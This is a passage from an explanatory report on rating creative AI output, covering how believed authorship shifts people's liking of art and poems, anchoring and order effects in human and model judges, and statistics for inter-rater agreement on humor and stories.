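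Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed the answers of the 9,152 people who named a favorite and had also judged who made it. These people called their favorite human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time. To allow for differences between people and between pictures, Chen and colleagues used the model

J_ij = βF_ij + α_i + γ_j + ε_ij.

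J_ij is 1 if person i judged picture j to be human-made and 0 otherwise, and F_ij is 1 if the picture was that person's favorite. The term α_i accounts for how readily the person says "human" in general, γ_j for how human-made the picture looks to everyone, and ε_ij for the remaining variation. The estimate of β was 22.1 percentage points. Someone who otherwise had a 50 percent chance of calling a picture human-made would have a 72 percent chance if it was their favorite. The 95 percent interval, allowing for variation between pictures as well as between people, is 19.6 to 24.6 points.

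| Comparison | Extra "human" judgments for the favorite (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 22.1 |
| Favorite made by AI | 21.8 |
| Favorite made by a person | 22.4 |
| People who had seen none of the pictures before | 22.6 |
| Favorite compared only with pictures that the same people tend to call human | 19.0–20.0 |
| Favorite wasn't the picture the person was surest was human-made | 20.7 |
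| People with the lowest opinion of AI art | 24.8 |
| People with the highest opinion of AI art | 16.6 |

The difference was about the same for AI-made favorites and no smaller for people who had never seen the pictures, so people were not simply recognizing famous paintings that they loved. A taste for a whole style, such as classical painting, explains only a small part of the difference.

For all 50 pictures, people who chose the picture as their favorite were more likely than everyone else to think it was human-made. Few people thought the AI-made *Ancient Gate* was human-made, but the share was 22 percent among those who chose it as their favorite and 9 percent among everyone else. In signal detection terms, liking a picture mostly shifted response bias toward "human" and hardly changed sensitivity. The difference was about as large among people who mainly looked for small errors (23.4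 points) as among those who openly treated good or creative art as human (23.8 points).

People with a low opinion of AI art picked an AI-made favorite 47 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those with the highest opinion. Among those who picked one, 80 percent of the low-opinion group thought a person had made it, compared with 56 percent of the high-opinion group. This was partly because the low-opinion group chose AI pictures that looked human-made to everyone, but they were also more likely than the high-opinion group to call the same picture human-made. The differences nearly offset each other, so 37 percent of the low-opinion group and 34 percent of the high-opinion group had an AI-made favorite that they credited to a person.

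The participants were readers of one blog, and the pictures came from generators available in 2024, so the percentages may not apply to other audiences or to pictures from current generators. A more serious problem is that people named a favorite after judging all the pictures, so they could have chosen it from those they already believed were human-made.

### Poems rated before the guess

To see whether the order of rating and guessing mattered, Chen and colleagues reanalyzed a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery in which the ratings came first. Participants read five poems by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the styles of other poets. They rated each poem from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities. The 230 participants who had no information about the authors then guessed whether a person or AI had written each poem.

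Participants rated ChatGPT's poems much higher than the human ones, at 5.30 on average against 4.18, and guessed that they were human more often, 61 percent of the time against 55 percent. Porter and Machery had suggested that readers take their preference for a poem as evidence that a person wrote it. Each additional point in a poem's quality rating was associated with an 11.5-point rise in the percentage of "human" guesses, with almost the same figure for ChatGPT's poems (11.7) and the human ones (11.4). This association is more than large enough to account for the gap in guesses. The 1.12-point difference in ratings predicts about 13 percentage points more "human" guesses for ChatGPT's poems, but the actual difference was only 6, so something else about the poems presumably made readers more suspicious of ChatGPT's or more trusting of the human ones.

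Participants rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, but they could have formed suspicions about the author while reading, before they had an opinion of the poem. The consent form described the study as one about authorship in poetry, and after the first poem, participants knew they would have to guess again.

Porter and Machery also gave two other groups, 466 people in all, a supposed author for the poems. Those who saw the name of a poet rated the poems 0.81 points higher than those who saw "an AI program." In the group that guessed, participants rated poems they believed were human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were AI-written, after allowing for differences between the poems. The similarity is suggestive, but the 0.81 is the effect of a label and includes the prestige of a known poet, while the 0.89 reflects a correlation between readers' guesses about authorship and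 their ratings.

### Why liking and belief go together

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, and more than one may be true. One is that believing a person made something increases people's enjoyment of it. The label experiments show that beliefs can have this effect, and it would explain why the link between liking and believed authorship was strongest among people who disliked AI art. But the link was still about two-thirds as strong among AI art's greatest admirers, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless many of them also prefer human authors.

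People may instead reason from their enjoyment that only a person could have made something so moving, and some said they did. When people explained their judgment of a picture by mentioning its merit, such as "a gorgeous composition," they had judged it human-made 80 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when they called it generic, soulless or something similar. But only 1.7 percent of the explanations for pictures mentioned merit, so this is evidence that the reasoning occurs, not that it is common.

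A shared cause could lead a viewer both to like a picture and to believe a person made it, even if neither opinion influenced the other. Recognition is one possible cause, but the results for newcomers and AI-made favorites rule it out as the main one. A feeling that someone intended every detail is harder to rule out, since an AI picture can evoke that feeling too.

The last possibility is that people want their answers to be consistent. Someone who has just praised a poem may be reluctant to attribute it to a machine, and the reverse, so ratings and guesses would be linked whichever came first. In an earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues, 65 people either rated pictures first or guessed their source first. The order made no difference, as we would expect if people want to be consistent, but this doesn't count against the other explanations.

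The two datasets therefore rule out some simple explanations, such as recognition of famous works, but can't show how much each remaining explanation contributes. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment based on research into mood. People in a good mood report being more satisfied with their lives, but this effect is smaller if someone points out the mood's cause. A researcher could play pleasant music while people look at pictures, and remind half of them that the music may be affecting how they feel. The reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and guessing "human" if people use enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, but should change the link little if belief raises enjoyment. The experiment would need a comparison group with an equally distracting reminder, because any interruption might change how people look at the pictures.

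### Collecting ratings and guesses

Researchers comparing the quality of two models' captions should hide the source, but raters can still form beliefs about it. If model B's captions seem more human than model A's, B may gain an advantage even in a blind test. The poetry figures give a rough estimate of this advantage. Suppose raters think people wrote 60 percent of B's captions and 50 percent of A's, and that beliefs about authorship caused the entire 0.89-point gap between poems readers thought were human and those they thought were AI-written. B's advantage would then be 0.1 × 0.89, or about 0.09 points, which could account for most of a 0.1-point lead but not for a 0.3-point lead.

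It is better to collect ratings before asking raters to guess who made the work, because a question about AI may make them suspicious of everything that follows. Asking after each item solves only part of the problem, as the poetry experiment shows, because the question can still affect ratings of later items. It is safer to collect every rating before mentioning authorship, then show the items again and ask who made them.

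The report should give each model's average rating, the share of its items that raters believed were human-made, and the ratings broken down by that belief. It shouldn't replace the overall comparison with one restricted to items that raters believed were human-made. If people guess "human" because they enjoyed a caption, this would discard many of the weaker captions from both models and could hide a real difference in quality.

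To measure the effect of belief itself, researchers have to assign the "AI" and "human" labels at random. A group that sees no label would show whether an AI label lowers ratings, a human label raises them, or both. Researchers can also collect a blind rating, reveal the source and ask for a second rating. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind in which people lowered their evaluation of an image after learning that AI had made it. Some raters will disbelieve any label, so it also helps to ask raters afterward who they think made the item.

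### Bias or a reason to value the work

Il Foglio calls the belief that a story is worth more because of the person behind it "an aesthetic prejudice." The argument is that the words are the same under either label, so if the rating changes, the rater must be responding to something else. Hume's advice to consider only the work supports the same view.

Readers try to work out what an author meant, and *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites research in which these guesses limit how they interpret a text. In one experiment the paper describes, people found metaphors more meaningful when they thought a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. A reader who learns that a program generated a moving poem about a dead child may reasonably feel that the poem has lost something, because nobody was grieving. People also value effort and a connection with the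 maker, and those who do aren't mistaken to rate a machine's work lower for lacking them.

Whether a label effect is a bias depends on what the study measures. The author's identity is relevant to how much people value a poem as one person's communication with another, but not to whether a text is coherent or matches a particular style. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people and a panel of language models which of two texts better captured a given style, and sometimes swapped the authorship labels. Both the people and the models favored texts labeled as human-written, according to Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities (2025). That preference is hard to defend as a way of valuing art, because the question was about style. The same is true of Raj and colleagues' readers, who rated texts lower when they were labeled as AI-generated, even when told to judge objective quality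 and coherence.

People who infer from a work's quality that a person made it can be wrong. In the art test, AI works made up 55.6 percent of the favorites and 52.2 percent of the other pictures that the same people judged. People who dislike AI art can love an AI picture that they wrongly credit to a person without contradicting themselves, but their enjoyment is not evidence that a person made it.

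## Anchors, order and other influences of the study design

An authorship label is information about the work, but ratings can also change because of a number, an example or a neighboring item that has no bearing on the work's quality. The best-studied of these influences is anchoring, in which people's judgments shift toward a value they saw beforehand.

### From the wheel of fortune to the rating page

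Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100, then asked them whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65, so each extra point on the wheel added about 0.36 points to the median estimate (20/55). Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

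People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there, but not nearly far enough.

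Rating studies have several such starting points. One is the preset score of the reference item in magnitude estimation. Another is the suggested answer that some researchers show raters and ask them to correct. Even without these, a rater who gives the first caption a 3 may score the next one by moving up or down from 3, and an answer to the first question on a page can become the starting point for the second.

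The size of the anchoring effect depends on how people encounter the number. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. It also found evidence of smaller or no effects for random numbers and for numbers that people happen to see. A meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides is a closer comparison for judgments without a correct answer. It covered 53 studies of the prices people say they would pay or accept, and found a moderate effect, smaller than early experiments had reported.

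In *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, Bornmann and Ganser (2025) asked 12,041 researchers to rate papers they had cited, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some first had to say whether the paper's quality was higher or lower than a random access code between 1 and 99. Each extra ten points in the code raised the rating by about one point. Knowing the paper well didn't weaken the effect. When researchers knew that the code was there as an anchor, the rise was 0.7 points, but that difference could be chance. In an earlier study by the same group, respondents only typed the code in, and it had no detectable effect. The effect may therefore depend on comparing the work with the number, which magnitude estimation asks raters to do for every item.

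Psychologists disagree about what causes anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. Another theory is that a high number brings favorable information to mind, so a rater who sees a 90 beside a caption looks for what is good about it. Or the number may change how the rater uses the scale without changing the rater's opinion. Researchers can check which is happening by asking raters to choose between two captions after the ratings. If only the use of the scale has changed, the anchor should not affect the choice.

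### The 2020 chatbot experiment

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) examined anchoring in the kind of study that AI researchers run. The researchers recruited 77 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker read 50 short Reddit conversations and rated three chatbots' replies for readability (fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (fitting the conversation). Workers could give any number as a rating.

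The experiment varied whether each worker also saw a reference reply and whether they rated readability and coherence on one screen or two. The reference was the reply a Reddit user had written, with its readability and coherence both fixed at 100. The table gives the average rating and the consistency of the ratings, measured by the intraclass correlation, where 1 means that raters score the replies in the same way.

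| Layout | Reference shown | Raters | Average rating | Consistency on readability | Consistency on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | No | 18 | 58.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both questions on one screen | Yes | 22 | 72.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One question per screen | No | 18 | 61.3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One question per screen | Yes | 19 | 69.0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reference moved average ratings closer to 100 in both layouts, by 14 points when both questions were on one screen and by about 8 when each question had its own screen. Consistency usually rose too. The largest increase was for coherence on separate screens, from 0.15 to 0.73, but consistency fell slightly for readability on separate screens.

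These figures need some caution because the groups were small. The consistency scores also probably apply to a whole group's average rating, since they mostly fall when Santhanam and colleagues split a group in two. Individual raters would have agreed with each other much less. Workers in the reference groups saw an example and a number together, so the study can't show which one changed the ratings. Workers who had no reference and could use any number had no way to know what a rating of 60 meant. Some of the rise in average ratings may therefore come from giving workers a scale rather than from a change in their opinion of the replies.

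The three chatbots were weak even for 2020. Santhanam and colleagues trained them from scratch, and programs of that type tended to write dull, generic replies. Most replies presumably deserved lower scores than the human one, so a pull toward 100 raised their scores. If a current model's reply deserved 130, the same reference would lower its score and understate how much better than the human reply raters found it.

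Santhanam and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain the higher consistency, yet they recommend magnitude estimation partly because it makes raters more consistent. Their experiment can't support that recommendation, because every group used magnitude estimation, so there was no comparison with an ordinary rating scale.

### Agreement without accuracy

An anchor can make raters agree more while making their ratings less accurate. A simple model shows how. Suppose a rater's score is a mixture of the rater's own opinion and the anchor:

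score = (1 − w) × opinion + w × anchor.

Here w is the anchor's weight. Suppose captions differ in how funny people find them on average, with a variance of 1, and individual opinions vary around each caption's average with a variance of 3. Without an anchor (w = 0), two raters' scores correlate at 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and one rater's scores correlate with the captions' true averages at 0.5.

Now the researcher shows raters a random suggested score for each caption, the same for all raters. These scores have a variance of 4, and raters give them half the weight in their ratings. The variance that raters share becomes 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, and their individual variance falls to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Two raters now correlate at 1.25/2, or about 0.63, but one rater's correlation with the true averages falls to 0.35. Adding raters wouldn't solve the problem, because even the average of a very large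 group would correlate with the true averages at only about 0.45, whereas it would correlate almost perfectly if nobody had seen a suggestion.

If the anchor is instead the same for every caption, all differences between captions and between raters shrink by half, so the ranking of the captions and the correlation between raters don't change. A constant anchor can still help by bringing strict and lenient raters onto the same scale, an effect the model leaves out.

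The main defense of reference items is that they give raters a shared, deliberately chosen anchor, so that one person's 60 means roughly the same as another's. Ranade's 2025 MIT master's thesis, *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for the Assessment of Subjective Qualities*, tested this idea on formality. People and language models judged how formal a piece of writing was and wrote pieces at a given level of formality, with and without a reference scale. Both performed significantly better with the scale.

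The thesis is good evidence that a scale can help people apply a convention. Formality has visible signs, such as contractions and forms of address, that a scale can illustrate. Funniness has fewer such signs, and raters may learn from a sample joke marked "5" to rate jokes of that type highly. The thesis also evaluated the models' ratings by how closely they matched people's ratings, so calling a model's ratings "better" partly means that they agree more closely with people's.

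Researchers can test whether a reference clarifies the scale or biases the ratings by giving different raters different references. Suppose earlier raters found one caption twice as funny as another. Half of a new group sees the weaker caption with a score of 50, and the other half sees the stronger one with a score of 100. If the references only define the scale, both halves should give any new caption about the same score. If scores drift toward 50 in one half and 100 in the other, the references are biasing them. Researchers can also ask other people to choose between pairs of captions without a reference. A good scale should make ratings better at predicting those choices, which is a stricter test than whether raters agree.

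### Suggestions from a language model

A suggested answer is a much stronger anchor than a reference item because it gives the rater a specific answer for each item. Researchers increasingly collect labels by having a language model propose answers and asking people to review them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how these suggestions affect people's answers.

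Their main experiment used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five raters read each excerpt and chose the themes that applied from a list of 20, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. A control group saw only the excerpt. Three other groups also saw the themes that GPT-4 had chosen, shown as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form. The researchers kept a theme if at least three of the five raters chose it. The full study, which also included a second set of conversations and a second model, involved 410 raters.

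The raters' majority choices included 40 percent of GPT-4's themes in the control group and 81 to 87 percent in the groups that saw the suggestions. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five raters chose rose from 8 percent to between 28 and 38 percent, and was highest when the form already had those themes highlighted. Raters with suggestions were no faster, although they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better.

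The suggestions also changed what raters found. Raters in the control group identified only four excerpts in which people based their decisions on data, while raters who saw a list of suggestions identified 19. Someone studying why New Yorkers got vaccinated would have drawn different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

The consequences are worse when researchers use such labels to score a model. Schroeder and colleagues treated the majority choices as correct and calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its themes that were correct with the share of the correct themes it found (1 is perfect). GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels but 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an openly available model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The scores rose because the second set of labels contained many of the model's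 own answers.

The suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would otherwise have missed in a long list, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation. Llama scored only 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, yet each model scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its own suggestions, so raters seem to have moved toward whichever model's suggestions they saw. Community workers had written the list of themes and applied it to the conversations themselves, so comparing both sets of labels with theirs would be a good way to find out whether the suggestions improved accuracy.

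The study concerned themes in conversations, and its raters were not specialists. But the danger should be at least as great for humor, because the text gives raters less to check a suggestion against. If raters see a model's "suggested rating: 4" beside each caption, their agreement with the model measures little except how readily they accept suggestions.

### Model judges and earlier scores

Anchors can also influence language models used as judges. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, including five pieces of creative writing. In one condition, the request described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than when they saw only the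 text, with drops ranging from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all eight models, scores for creative writing fell by an average of 0.28 points.

This effect differs somewhat from the anchoring that Tversky and Kahneman described. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told the text was a revision, and 4.36 when also given an attempt number and an earlier score. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, so the drop looks more like a reaction to a failed attempt than a pull toward a number. On one summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether high scores would have raised the models' ratings.

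Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score had mixed results. On the summary, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the rating, but GPT-4.1 still scored the text 0.46 points lower than with no history, about as large a drop as without the instruction. When GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories, a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76 to 68 percent, and the instruction prevented this loss. Kapetanovic and colleagues advise leaving earlier scores out of the request whenever possible.

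Other people's opinions can have a similar effect. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) asked three models that return a choice or score without written reasoning to pick the funnier of two short texts in 1,500 pairs. They told the models that 80 percent of earlier readers had preferred one text and 20 percent the other, but to judge only the texts. When they swapped these invented percentages, one model, Perplexity Decider, changed its choice in 40 percent of the pairs. It changed its choice in fewer than 0.1 percent when they repeated a request unchanged, so checking its consistency this way would not have revealed the problem.

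### Order, contrast, range and halo effects

Order effects arise when an item is rated higher or lower because of where it appears. If people choose the caption on the left 55 percent of the time regardless of content, and model A's caption is always on the left, A will seem better than an equally good model. Researchers can cancel out this advantage by counterbalancing, which means showing A's caption on the left in half of the judgments and on the right in the other half. With long lists, each rater should get a different random order. Otherwise, raters will always judge the same captions while they are still learning the task or after they have tired.

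The letters that identify the items can have an effect of their own. To separate letters from positions, Agrawal and Mamidi presented each pair in four ways: as it was, with the letters swapped, with the positions swapped, and with both swapped. If p₀, p_L, p_P and p_LP are the probabilities that the model gives to one particular text in these four versions, and the text comes first in the original, then

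advantage of first position = (p₀ + p_L − p_P − p_LP)/2.

On the humor pairs, Perplexity Decider favored the first position by 4.6 percentage points, and another model, Jev, favored the second by 2.3. A third model, Clef Flash, had no measurable position preference but favored the text labeled A over the one labeled B by 8.6 points. If A had always come first, Clef Flash would have seemed to prefer whichever text came first. These results are from models, but researchers can also test people with the same four versions of each pair, which combine both orders with both labelings.

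In a contrast effect, a rating shifts away from the quality of the previous item. An ordinary caption may seem weak after an excellent one and quite good after a poor one. Anchoring shifts ratings the opposite way, so researchers can't assume which direction the previous item will move a rating. When a study compares two models, random order gives both models' captions the same chance of following a strong or weak one, so neither model benefits on average. Random order doesn't make individual scores more accurate, and a caption that only three people rated may have followed a weak one all three times. Researchers who record the order can check afterward whether ratings depended on the previous item.

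Range effects occur because people tend to spread their ratings of a set of items over the scale they are given. A decent caption can therefore get a 5 in a weak set and a 2 in a strong one, which makes averages from two studies hard to compare even when both used the same question and scale. Giving every rater the same few practice captions, from very weak to very good, makes the range clear before scoring starts. Including some of the same captions in both studies then shows how differently their raters used the scale. When Agrawal and Mamidi replaced the original rating levels with three or seven levels, the models' scores shifted but their ranking often stayed the same, so rankings are usually safer to compare than averages.

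A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression, or their answer to one question, influences their answers to other questions. A rater who loves a story may also call it original, coherent and well written without considering each quality. The usual remedy is to ask about each quality separately, and Santhanam and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made raters more consistent. In their own results without a reference, however, consistency on coherence was 0.76 when workers answered the readability and coherence questions on one screen and only 0.15 when they answered them on separate screens. One possible reason is that workers who saw both questions together reused their readability scores for coherence, so their agreement about coherence mainly reflected their agreement about readability. The groups had only 18 people each, so this is far from certain, but the possibility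 is a reason not to judge a questionnaire by consistency alone.

Researchers can separate the questions more thoroughly by having different people rate different qualities, so that no rater has an earlier answer to copy. When one person must rate several qualities, clear definitions help. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a test of programs that draw pictures containing long passages of text, has raters score the shapes of the letters, the correctness of the text, the layout and the meaning separately. A spelling mistake lowers the score for meaning only if it changes the picture's intended message. The raters see the pictures in random order and don't know which program made them, what the automatic scores were or what other raters thought.

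Some studies can't remove an anchor, for example when a website always displays an average rating. The researcher can instead vary the anchor at random and measure its effect, as Bornmann and Ganser did with access codes. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does something similar with model judges, replacing the usual top-scoring reference answer with ones worth 1 to 4. In the caption study, half of the raters could see an average of 2 beside a caption and the other half an average of 4. If the two groups rate the caption 2.9 and 3.3 on average, each extra point in the displayed average raises ratings by 0.4/2, or 0.2 points. If the website's displayed averages put model B half a point ahead of model A, the display alone would give B a lead of about 0.1 points. A group that sees no average would show how people rate the captions without an anchor.

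## Measuring and explaining disagreement between raters

Raters disagree about jokes and stories even when a study hides who wrote each item, shuffles the items and shows no numbers that could anchor their ratings. Some raters click without reading, while others read carefully and find different things funny. Researchers need to know how much raters disagree to decide how many to recruit, and why they disagree to interpret an average score. Measuring disagreement takes more than counting how often two people give the same answer.

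### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose Ella and Finn each label the same 100 jokes as funny or not funny.

| | Finn: funny | Finn: not funny |
|---|---|---|
| Ella: funny | 65 | 15 |
| Ella: not funny | 15 | 5 |

They give the same label to 70 jokes, which sounds like good agreement. But each of them calls 80 percent of the jokes funny. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "funny" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the jokes and "not funny" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so they would have agreed on 68 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

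κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06.

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If Ella and Finn had each called only half of the jokes funny, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and the same 70 matches would have given a kappa of 0.40.

Kappa also depends on the mix of items. Two raters who each disagree with the majority on one joke in ten, independently of each other, agree 82 percent of the time whatever the jokes are. Their kappa is 0.64 if the majority finds half of the jokes funny, but only 0.25 if the majority finds 95 percent of them funny. A low kappa for a set of mostly good jokes therefore doesn't mean that the raters were worse than those in another study.

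Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. A weighted version counts near misses on a rating scale as partial agreement. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters. Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss's kappa when every rater judges every item and Krippendorff's alpha otherwise. However, Fleiss's formula requires only that each item have the same number of ratings, and different items can have different raters.

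Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average distance between any two ratings in the data, whichever items they belong to. The researcher chooses how to measure distance, and that choice affects alpha. Suppose two raters give three captions the scores 1 and 2, 3 and 3, and 5 and 4. With squared differences, D_o is 0.67 and D_e is 4, so alpha is 0.83. If any two different scores count as equally far apart, alpha is only 0.29, because the raters matched exactly on just one caption.

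The intraclass correlation, which suits numerical ratings, is the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from differences between items:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_residual).

V_raters measures how much raters differ in strictness, and V_residual covers everything else. Researchers who care only about how raters order the items leave out V_raters. If Ella scores every caption exactly one point higher than Finn, the version without V_raters equals 1, while the full version is lower.

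### What an average hides

All three statistics can describe how well individual raters agree. Studies often report the reliability of the group's average instead, and this can be much higher. The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two:

R_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rater, k is the number of raters, and R_k is the reliability of their average. If r is 0.15 and there are 18 raters, R_k is 2.7/3.55, or 0.76. Averaging has this effect because everyone's rating contains the part of their opinion that people share, while individual differences partly cancel out. These numbers match one group of 18 workers in the 2020 chatbot experiment, whose consistency of 0.76 for coherence probably means that any two workers' ratings correlated at only about 0.15.

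In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces. The women were divided into two groups with different instructions. For the paintings, the ratings of two women in the same group correlated at only about 0.2 on average, but the group's average ratings had a reliability of 0.92, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for 47 raters. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, a study of how beautiful people find photographs, found a similar pattern. Individual raters correlated with one another at only about 0.40, but when the researchers repeatedly split the raters in half, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.976.

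If an average rating is reliable, another sample from the same population would give nearly the same average, but people in that population may still have different tastes. If half of all readers give a caption a 1 and the other half give it a 5, its average in any large sample will be close to 3, about the same as for a caption that everyone gives a 3. A magazine might well prefer the caption that half of its readers love, but its editors can't identify it from the averages. They also need the spread of ratings, or at least the share of readers who gave each caption the top score.

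### Typical levels of agreement

In *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis*, Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2017) had about 1,300 people online rate 27,282 Spanish tweets. Raters first said whether a tweet was meant to be humorous. If they said yes, they rated how funny it was by choosing one of five emoji.

Two studies of stories used longer questionnaires. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had ten creative writing experts judge 48 stories using 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending worked and whether the story had a subtext. Three experts judged each story. In *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams asked people and 12 language models to describe a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of a comic novel. Creative writing students scored the stories on ten criteria, with two students rating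 each story.

| Judgment | Study | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet meant to be humorous? | Castro and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.57 |
| How funny is the tweet? | Castro and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.16 |
| Does the story pass a given test? | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Fleiss's kappa | 0.27 to 0.66, average 0.41 |
| How many of the 14 tests does it pass? | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Correlation | 0.69 |
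| What does it score on a given criterion? | Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams | Weighted kappa | 0.48 |
| What is its total score? | Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams | Correlation | 0.58 |

Raters agreed much more about whether a tweet was a joke than about how funny it was. One reason is that most of the jokes were weak. Tweets counted as humorous averaged only 1.35 on the five-point scale, so the differences in funniness that raters could agree on were small. With a single-rater reliability of 0.16, the average of four ratings has a reliability of only 0.43. Reaching 0.80 would take about 21 ratings per tweet.

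Raters agreed more about stories, but the stories differed so much in quality that agreement was easier. A quarter of the stories in *Art or Artifice?* came from *The New Yorker* and passed 85 percent of the tests, while those by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 passed between 9 and 30 percent. In the pterodactyl study, average total scores ranged from 32 out of 100 for the weakest model to 80 for GPT-4. Experts comparing stories by two current models would not see such obvious gaps and would probably agree less.

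Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend that one expert apply all 14 tests to a story, because experts agreed more about the total than about individual tests. One expert's 14 answers still can't replace the judgments of 14 people. If every test were an independent measurement of the same quality, the Spearman-Brown formula would predict a correlation of 0.91 between two experts' totals, but the actual correlation was 0.69. Either the tests measure different qualities, or an expert who dislikes a story tends to fail it on several tests.

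Close comparisons between jokes produce some of the lowest agreement. To check the language-model judge in *HumorGen*, three master's students picked the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs. The researchers had chosen them from 12 candidates, partly because they agreed with one another on practice items. They were unanimous on 19 pairs, or 31.7 percent. The instructions didn't mention ties, so three people choosing at random would have been unanimous on 25 percent of pairs, or 15 on average. If they could also choose a tie, and did so as often as they chose each joke, the chance rate would have been 11 percent. Without ties, random choices would produce 19 or more unanimous pairs about 15 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the three shared any taste in these jokes.

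*HumorGen* also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, but this counts the language model as one of the raters. The figure is also inconsistent with the votes. Two people chose the same joke in about 54 percent of pairs, and the model chose the same joke as an individual person 52 percent of the time. When raters choose between two jokes, that much agreement gives an alpha of no more than about 0.07.

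Agreement varies even more between questions than between studies. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gathered published agreement figures for hundreds of qualities people look for in texts. Raters agreed well on whom a dark-humor meme was mocking (a kappa of 0.72) and on whether a television scene was a parody (an alpha of 0.82). They agreed poorly on how original a joke's premise was (a kappa of 0.19) and on how funny a text was (an alpha of 0.12). These figures come from different studies with different items and statistics, so small differences between them mean little. But the pattern is plausible, since raters can point to evidence in a text for how a joke works but not for how much they enjoyed it.

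### Sources of disagreement

A rating combines several influences. In a simple model, the rating that person j gives to item i on occasion t is

x_ijt = m + s_i + b_j + p_ij + e_ijt.

The overall average is m. The term s_i is the item's general appeal, which reflects shared taste and is why raters agree at all. The person's general leniency is b_j, p_ij is how much more or less this person likes this item than others do, and e_ijt is noise that would differ if the person rated the item again.

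Careless rating mostly adds noise, and researchers can catch some of it with items that have an obvious answer. Castro and colleagues first showed raters three tweets that were clearly jokes or clearly not, and excluded the ratings of anyone who got one wrong. This removed about 6 percent of the ratings but raised alpha for funniness only from 0.14 to 0.16. Some careless raters may have remained, since someone can pass three easy questions and then stop paying attention.

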